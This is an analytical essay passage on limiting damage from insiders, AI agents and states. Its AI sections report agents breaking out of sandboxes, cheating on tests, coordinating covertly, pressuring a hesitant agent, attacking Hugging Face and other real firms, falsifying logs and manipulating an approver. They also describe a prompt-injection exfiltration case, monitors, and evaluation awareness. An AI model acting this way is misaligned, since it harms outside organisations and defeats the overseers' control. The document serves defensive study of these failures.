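Product names do not reliably show which agents share a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A laboratory that used one to review the other would be relying on a single model, and both would tend to make the same errors.

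The provider can affect every copy at the same time, and so can a government with power over the provider. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so any customer that depended on them lost all its agents at once. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had a smaller problem of this kind in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how commercial models refused to help the company analyse a break-in because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used a model with openly available weights on its own computers. A laboratory whose work cannot be interrupted should also keep a second model ready.

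### The case for treating AI models as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that AI models already meet the American government's definition of an insider risk. Under this definition, an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that does harm, "wittingly or unwittingly".

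AI models have authorised access to sensitive government systems. The Pentagon runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on the platform may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

The evidence of harm comes mostly from experiments in which models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, lied to their overseers and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such behaviour in artificial tests does not prove that models will do the same at work. But models also make mistakes, and these can count because the definition does not require bad intentions.

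Most official programmes against insider threats define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so their rules for vetting insiders, monitoring them and removing their access may not apply to an AI model. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model under the conditions in which they will use it, monitor it continuously and block harmful acts. Agencies would also decide in advance what conduct would lead them to remove a model's access.

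This is a good argument for closing the gap in the rules. Pistillo and colleagues are less convincing when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Dismissing a disloyal employee removes the problem, but shutting down one agent leaves every other copy running, and a fault in one is strong evidence that the others share it.

Agents also work much faster than people. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of the break-in, which covers about 17,600 actions by AI agents in four and a half days, an average of almost three a minute. Methods that depend on a colleague noticing a grievance or a change of mood over several months are too slow to catch an agent working at that speed.

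In other ways, an AI agent is easier to guard against than a human insider. A laboratory can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, which it can't do with a job applicant. It can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's private life, and can often read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. It can also take away an agent's access on slight suspicion without harming an innocent person's career.

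### Keeping authority outside the model

A language model only produces text. When an agent "reads a file" or "makes a payment", the model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out. The designer can put limits in that software, and they will apply whatever the model has been persuaded to request. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told a conference in October, according to MeriTalk (2026). He recommended a gateway that monitors what goes into and out of the model and can cut off its access. His company sells security products, but the principle applies to any supplier's gateway.

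Each agent needs its own identity, with its own credentials. If 50 agents share a password, staff cannot tell from the logs which of them deleted a database, and cannot shut out one without shutting out all 50. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on exposed credentials belonging to software services.

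An agent should also have fewer permissions than the person it works for. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told the same conference that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. A key holder at the laboratory may ask an agent to summarise her email, but this should not let the agent approve a release of the weights. The agent should get only the permissions that the task requires and that she has. Without the second condition, an employee could use a powerful agent to do things that the laboratory forbids her to do.

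For every request, the software then has to check which agent made it, for what task, which file or destination it names, and how much the agent has already used. It refuses anything that the rules do not expressly allow.

An agent that can read private data and send messages outside could leak the data, even if every request passes its checks. The danger is greatest when the agent also receives text from strangers, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents an attacker from stealing data this way, so no agent should have all three.

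The laboratory could split such a job between two agents. One reads invoices from outside and passes on only an amount, a date and an account number. The other compares these with the private accounts. If the first agent could pass on free text, that text might contain the attacker's instructions, and the split would achieve little. Even an agent that cannot communicate with the outside could follow a hidden instruction to delete files, so the laboratory has to limit its ability to delete files separately.

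An AI system that can send data only to approved destinations can still leak it. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested a feature of Anthropic's Claude that let the model run code but connect only to certain websites. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how he used hidden instructions to make Claude upload a user's private data to his own Anthropic account. The upload was allowed because Anthropic's service was on the approved list and the software did not check whose account would receive the data. Rehberger suggested restricting the connection to the user's own account. Anthropic at first treated his report as outside its programme for security flaws, but later said this was a mistake.

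### Instructions are not barriers

Instructing a model not to use the internet is much easier than cutting its connection, but the instruction only makes misuse less likely.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that the prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped of its own accord, and in two of the runs it concluded that the company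 must be part of the exercise.

In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Mythos 5 had called this "NOT okay" in its reasoning. An internal research model that reached real targets stopped itself, but a designer cannot count on a model to do so. According to Kumari, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 often continued its attack on the GitHub project even after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

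Good instructions are still worth having. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during one test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Such measures make a failure less likely but don't reduce the largest possible loss. If 10% of 1,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction still leaves one agent, which may be enough to cause that loss.

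Technical limits don't stop an agent from doing harm with actions that the rules allow. If an agent may pay suppliers up to $500, it can pay a forged invoice for $450. The spending cap limits the loss, but the software won't detect the fraud because it checks only that the right agent asked for a permitted amount.

The effects are harder to foresee when many agents do something that would be harmless if only one did it. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Each agent only saved a file, using credentials that OpenAI had given it for installing software, and at this stage none of them exploited a flaw.

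### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents using the same store attacked another company. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the outside investigation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

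OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve secret text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet or to one another.

All the sandboxes could, however, reach Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch software. It was therefore a possible path between any two agents, and from any agent to the outside. Tens of thousands of sandboxes that looked like separate trust domains all depended on this one service.

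Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed and often had a large budget to keep trying.

On 8 July, an agent in this position began writing messages into folder names in Artifactory. It needed only the permissions for installing packages. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned one another work and persuaded agents expecting to fail anyway to take risks for the group.

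Most of this effort went into cheating. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the secret text for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a program would check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the text and passed.

The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then turned to Hugging Face for information about the scoring. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and it posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of one system to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

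About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, many after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Approvals are worthless if any agent can write them, so they have to come through a channel that agents can't write to.

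### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity took Artifactory down on 4 July. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the system offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed a credential that many agents had shared, which also happened to erase the message board. But the managers in charge did not realise that agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

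The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so better detection alone would not have prevented it. Someone also needed the authority and a clear duty to stop the test. Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that people, not the AI, had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after the warnings. He is right about those decisions, but the agents' conduct is still just as dangerous for the next company whose staff misjudge an alarm.

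### What stopped the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 agents that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared time limit. Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI was trying to halt the attack.

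On 13 July, Hugging Face ended what remained of the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alarms, had connected several suspicious signals. Staff revoked the stolen credentials, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one posted a note telling the others.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. Some of them then attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to a group of machines there. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

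OpenAI took longer to stop every copy. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. A laboratory should therefore keep a current list of where each model is running and practise shutting down every copy.

The outside investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope, focused it on the week of the attack and could remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The three investigators could not read all the records in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model was often too charitable towards the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

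About 7% of the records also contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Records that people rely on should therefore come from software that the agent cannot reach.

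### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment in which these agents ran. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, and is placing separate network controls around the sandbox and around the larger group of machines. Agents doing high-risk work are no longer allowed to access the internet, directly or through another service. These changes address the main design fault, which was that one shared service could break the isolation of every sandbox.

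OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had not monitored the July tests in this way. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

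The most useful change may be that, for the most serious alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, uncertainty had allowed the test to continue. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause. At the average speed of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 160 actions in that hour. Limits on what each agent can reach have to contain the damage until the pause.

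Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models attacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI's safeguards were not uniquely weak.

### How often models leave a sandbox

Anthropic has since published figures on how often its models break out when they have the chance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files that lay outside the sandbox:

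| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that developers can make this behaviour much rarer. But 3.1% is still high for a laboratory with many agents. If each opportunity carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one escape would pass 50% after 23 opportunities and reach about 96% after 100. The rate in everyday work should be lower, because most tasks give an agent less reason to escape than these scenarios did.

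The real rate could also be higher than the test suggests if the models behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a separate set of behavioural tests in which Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, and by Opus 5.5 in 36%. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The laboratory should therefore use such figures to compare models, but set its loss limit as if an escape will happen.

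### Whether a person must approve

At the October conference, two American officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise agents. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited money for contractors. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with narrow permissions and continuous monitoring to limit the risk.

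The July attack supports Rojas on the arithmetic. If one person had spent a minute on each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, the review would have taken 37 eight-hour working days. A reviewer would also have learned little from many of the actions. If an agent had asked permission to create a folder in a package store, it would probably have received it, and the danger could be seen only by looking at what hundreds of agents were doing with those folders.

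Phogat's position is stronger for acts that are rare and hard to undo. When Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to the GitHub project, it needed the maintainer's approval. The model invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, but the attack failed. The case also shows that an agent may try to manipulate whoever approves its work, so the approver needs information that does not come from the agent.

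OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, offers a compromise in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July records it tested. This would save people a lot of attention, but if the reviewer misjudges the same actions as the agent, nobody will be asked about them.

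The two officials may disagree less than they seem to, because Phogat did not say that a person should approve every step. The laboratory could let agents read test data or run small experiments without approval, as long as they stay within their limits. It could require a person's approval for acts such as deleting backups or giving an agent new permissions, and keep the three key holders for the weights. Staff would then consider a few dozen requests a day instead of 2,000.

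The laboratory also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an agent's request or an alarm. An agent that sends a request at night should wait for a reply, even if this wastes the night's work. An unanswered alarm should lead to a shutdown. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test automatically if staff do not respond to a serious alarm within a short time.

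## Testing whether the bound holds

The laboratory has limited what its staff and agents can reach, but its managers know this mainly from diagrams and settings. To find out whether the limits work, somebody has to try to exceed them.

The claim must first be specific enough for a test to disprove it, which "the weights are secure" is not. A testable version would be: "The backup administrator, using everything in her trust domain, cannot get more than 10 gigabytes of the weights out of the laboratory in seven days, as long as the data limiter works and nobody knowingly helps her." This names an actor, a loss and the assumptions. If a tester gets 11 gigabytes out under those conditions, the claim is false. If the tester succeeds only by breaking the limiter, the claim has not been disproved, but the laboratory has learned that one of its assumptions is weak.

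The tester should get exactly what the administrator has, including her account, badge, laptop and knowledge of the office routine. More access could let the tester succeed where she would fail, while less would make this a test of protection against outsiders. The tester may also deceive other staff, because a real insider could. If the tester talks the help desk into resetting three key holders' accounts, the bound has failed even if every program worked as intended. A dummy file can stand in for the weights.

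### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has regularly used mock attacks to test security at nuclear power plants since 1991, according to its *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Each plant had a test about every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about every three years afterwards, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Security* (2016).

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes the method. Inspectors walk around the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then plan mock attacks on the site's apparent weak points, with help from members of US Special Operations Command. The attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", the smallest group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the fuel.

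An exercise is "effective" if the guards show that the site's approved plan works, and "ineffective" if they do not. It is "marginal" if they save the target set as a whole but lose part of it. It is "indeterminate" if something distorted the result, such as the guards winning with tactics outside their plan. Of 33 exercises in 2025, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of very low security significance. That classification mainly determines how much further action the NRC takes, so it is weak evidence of what real attackers would have achieved.

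These exercises test people, equipment and plans together, which inspecting documents cannot do. But they are artificial. Nobody uses real bullets or explosives. Before 2001, controllers judged who had shouted "Bang!" first, and laser guns now settle this more accurately. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the plant, so the participants know that an attack is coming. The mock attackers are limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the "design basis threat", the official description of what a plant must be able to resist. The NRC also cancelled two exercises in 2025 because of bad weather, although a real attacker might choose to attack in such conditions.

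Staff can also learn the test. Lochbaum describes how inspectors checked security cameras by holding up cards with symbols along the fence. They always used the same few cards, so staff told the people watching the screens which symbols to expect. When the inspectors secretly changed the cards, someone reported seeing a symbol from the old set. Advance knowledge also spoiled a 2003 test at the Y-12 uranium site, where guards did suspiciously well in all four mock attacks, according to *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the American watchdog group POGO.

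A live exercise can expose a mistake that all the models share. Dozens of computer simulations had shown the guards at the Los Alamos laboratory winning. But in a 1997 test, US Army Special Forces had to "steal" more uranium than one person could carry, and they bought a garden cart, loaded it and left. Finding the weakness did not lead to a quick fix. The facility failed another test in 2000, and the last weapons-grade material did not leave it until 2005.

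After 2028, the NRC plans to stop conducting its own exercises and instead observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. This should reduce the cost, but it also means that each plant will plan its own test, and the plant has reasons to want a good result.

### Default drills and deliberate faults

Clearing houses rehearse a member's bankruptcy. Under the CPSS-IOSCO standard, they should test their default procedures with members at least once a year. In a typical drill, the clearing house declares an imaginary default and sends the other members a made-up portfolio, which they have to value and bid on before a deadline.

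A drill of this kind tests whether the right people answer the telephone, whether their software can read the portfolio and whether they can price it in time. It cannot show what they would pay, because they have no money at risk. The members who bid for Einar Aas's positions in 2018 were risking their own money in a market that had just moved sharply. A drill is therefore better evidence about t_s, the time needed to stop a loss, than about the size of the loss.

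Operators of large computer services test them by causing real failures, a practice called fault injection. Around 2010, the video company Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off randomly chosen servers while customers are using them. It runs during working hours, when engineers can repair whatever breaks. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres. Engineers usually begin these tests with a small share of customers and stop if the service gets worse than expected.

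Fault injection has an advantage over a drill because servers respond to an injected fault as they would to a real one. It can reveal that two supposedly separate services both depend on a third, a dependency that a diagram may omit. But it covers only the faults someone chose to inject, and random faults do not closely resemble a deliberate attack. As with the N−1 rule for power grids, testing a loss bound would mean disabling everything that one trust domain controls. This is best done on a copy of the system, in case the bound is false.

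### Tests for data leaving a protected network

At the laboratory, a tester could place a terabyte of random data inside the enclave and try to send it out. Random data cannot be compressed, so the amount that arrives outside shows how much information the limiter let through. If the limiter allows 132 kilobits per second, no more than about 1.4 gigabytes should arrive in a day. A machine outside the enclave should do the counting, because a fault in the limiter could also make its own records wrong.

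Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold when everything else fails, so a fair test gives the tester full control of every computer inside the enclave. The tester should also use all outgoing connections at once, in case each has its own limit and nobody has added up the limits.

Even a simple test can be worth doing. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, they were running on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* says that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which helped run the tests, knew of the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed it. The affected organisations had not noticed either, according to The Record. Trying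 to open an outside website from one of those machines would have revealed the connection in seconds.

Such tests cover only the routes the tester tries. A clean result on the network does not rule out someone photographing a screen or walking out with a disk. The result may also be out of date by the following week if an engineer opens a new connection.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a test fails with probability p each time, independently of the other tests. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

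(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. If the laboratory tests its alarm 30 times and staff always cut the connection in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. The laboratory would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that limit to one in 1,000.

A nuclear plant that has two exercises every three years needs 45 years to complete 30, and one that has only one every three years needs 90. Pooling results across plants helps somewhat. Two of 33 exercises were ineffective, a rate of 6% with a corresponding upper limit of about 18%, but this is an industry average and may hide one badly defended site.

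AI agents are much cheaper to test, and the laboratory could run 3,000 trials overnight. But the trials would not be independent if they all used the same situation, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently in real use. The rule also applies only to failures that happen by chance. An opponent who finds the one route that works can use it every time, so one successful attack would disprove the bound even after a hundred had failed.

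### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and sending them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy payloads, but the six under one wing had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next morning. It sat at Barksdale for about nine hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads, which nobody had reported missing. They had been outside proper custody for about 36 hours.

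The design had several checks, any one of which should have prevented this. The Air Force's investigation found that the crew in the storage building did not examine all the missiles as the rules required. The crew that towed them away did not check them either, and the control centre did not look up the missiles' status in its records. The aircraft's navigator inspected only the side with the dummy payloads. Staff were also working from a schedule that did not show an earlier change to which missiles were to go.

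These checks were not independent, because every crew believed the missiles were harmless and so had the same reason not to look. The Air Force had already moved more than 200 of them without trouble, which probably made the crews more confident. But if each flight carried 12 missiles, that was only about 17 flights, and by the 3/n rule the failure rate could still have been as high as 18% per flight.

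In October 2007, the Air Force blamed an erosion of weapons-handling standards at the two bases. It removed several commanders and barred dozens of airmen from nuclear work. In February 2008, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the problem to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear weapons among senior leaders. The task force's explanation seems more convincing, since so many separate crews had stopped following the same rules. The Air Force afterwards banned storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together. This is a better remedy than telling people to be careful, because it still helps when crews are careless.

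### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

A bound can also stop holding because an organisation connects something new to its systems. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier, got into Anthropic's internal systems through software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws.

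In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that Cathedral says its AI agents got into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours through ordinary software for administration, sales, personnel and computing. The agents reportedly reached salaries, job offers, transcripts of meetings and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral concluded in a draft report that weaknesses in everyday business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. It also says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

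Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of systems, but says that these did not give it source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did.

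TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic told The Washington Post its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and added, "We shut off their access the same day." "The same day" means the day Anthropic noticed. 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*, give Anthropic's dates as 8 October for the intrusion and 10 October for its discovery. In two days, the slow thief at the laboratory, who sends out 0.1 megabytes a second, would get about 17 gigabytes of the weights, well over the 10-gigabyte limit.

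The intrusion also exposed contact and account details for about 100 South Korean business accounts. Anthropic told South Korea's privacy regulator on 31 October and its customers on 7 November. Anthropic says Cathedral has confirmed in writing that it deleted the data. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November, according to *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수* (안 and 서, 2026).

Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that several security researchers told The Independent this was a basic failure in suppliers' software, not a sophisticated AI attack. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and said that managing such suppliers is hard for everyone but that Anthropic could have done better. His view seems fair on the evidence so far, though neither side has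 named the suppliers or the flaws.

The weights may have been safe throughout, but the episode is weak evidence that the barriers protecting them work, because it is unclear whether Cathedral tried to get past those barriers. The dispute over what Cathedral did would also be easier to settle if a third party had recorded the whole test. The map should include, as an actor, each supplier whose software can read the laboratory's internal data, and a tester should at some point start with that supplier's access.

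### Signs that a bound is no longer real

Full tests are expensive, so the laboratory also needs signs that it can check every month:

- Emergency access works when there is no emergency.
- Approvals arrive within seconds of the request, so nobody can have read it.
- Nobody has restored a backup, recovered a lost key or shut down every agent in the past year. Terry Childs's manager relied on a recovery method that he had never tried.
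- One administrator can change the settings of two barriers that are supposed to be independent.
- A temporary connection is still open after its job is done. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samyang Group affiliates fined over breach of 150,000 people’s data* describes a file server that a South Korean company left online after it had finished transferring data. A hacker used it to take 1.3 terabytes.
- Old test servers and unused software interfaces still work. South Korea's privacy regulator lists both among the causes of this year's breaches, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges*.

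## Bounding what a state can gain by breaking an agreement

The laboratory can dismiss an administrator or switch off an agent, but no authority has that kind of power over a state. A government that breaks an agreement can also use its police and army to keep inspectors out. Other states can still limit what it gains if they notice the breach and act before it is complete.

Breakout time, T_b, is the time a state needs, once it starts breaking an agreement, to gain what the agreement forbids. The design condition is

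T_b > t_d + t_r,

where t_d is the detection time and t_r is the time other states need to respond effectively. If a state needs 12 months to build a weapon, and the others take four months to notice and five to stop it, they have three months to spare. If its breakout time falls to eight months, the same inspectors and the same response will be a month too late.

The condition resembles the formula for the laboratory's losses, except that the gain comes all at once. A state with only half the plutonium it needs cannot build a bomb, so a response at any time before it finishes one can prevent the whole gain.

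### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to build them. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

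The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components. Its traditional timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
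| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For metal, the IAEA's detection goal is three or four times longer than the conversion time. Even if the two matched, other states would have no time to respond. Making a bomb would take somewhat longer than the conversion time, which leaves out transport and final assembly and assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. But the IAEA's goals are still better suited to deterring a state than to guaranteeing that others can stop it.

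Inspectors cannot check everything, so they also choose a detection probability, traditionally 90%, 50% or 20% depending on the material and the check. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state has to empty four to get a significant quantity. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is about

(1 − n/200)^4.

Inspectors have to open 87 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. This assumes they recognise an emptied container when they open it. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

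A state can also take small amounts of nuclear material over many months, as Leonid Smirnov did at Podolsk. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by comparing what entered a plant with what left it and what remains.

In the early 1990s, inspectors learned that some states had nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The IAEA, which had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, began checking whether they were also complete, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. For each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, its analysts now trace every plausible path to a significant quantity of nuclear material, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. This is much like listing the ways someone could steal the laboratory's weights.

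### The Iran deal's one-year breakout time

In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The American government wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in the form of a gas, which would have saved it about 900 units. It could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of an old design, each of which produced roughly 0.9 units a year. The breakout time was therefore about

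(5,400 − 900) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year.

Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Starting from that stock, it would have needed only about 1,500 units of enrichment work, which would have taken about two months. American officials estimated two to three months.

Inspectors monitored the declared enrichment plants closely, and the deal allowed at most 24 days to settle disputes over access to suspicious sites. If inspectors noticed a breakout within a month, other states would have had about 11 months to respond.

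The United States left the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019 and started enriching to 60% in 2021. By June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium at that level, and American intelligence estimated that Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week. That month, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then restricted inspections. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to bring back UN sanctions in September. In November 2025, the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the June attacks.

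Iran shortened its breakout time openly over several years, so detection was never the main problem. The other parties had far more than 11 months to respond, but they could not agree on how to restore the limits. A designer who estimates t_r should therefore consider what other governments will do, as well as how fast they could do it. The bombing made detection harder, because inspectors could no longer say how much enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

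### A proposed agreement to limit AI training

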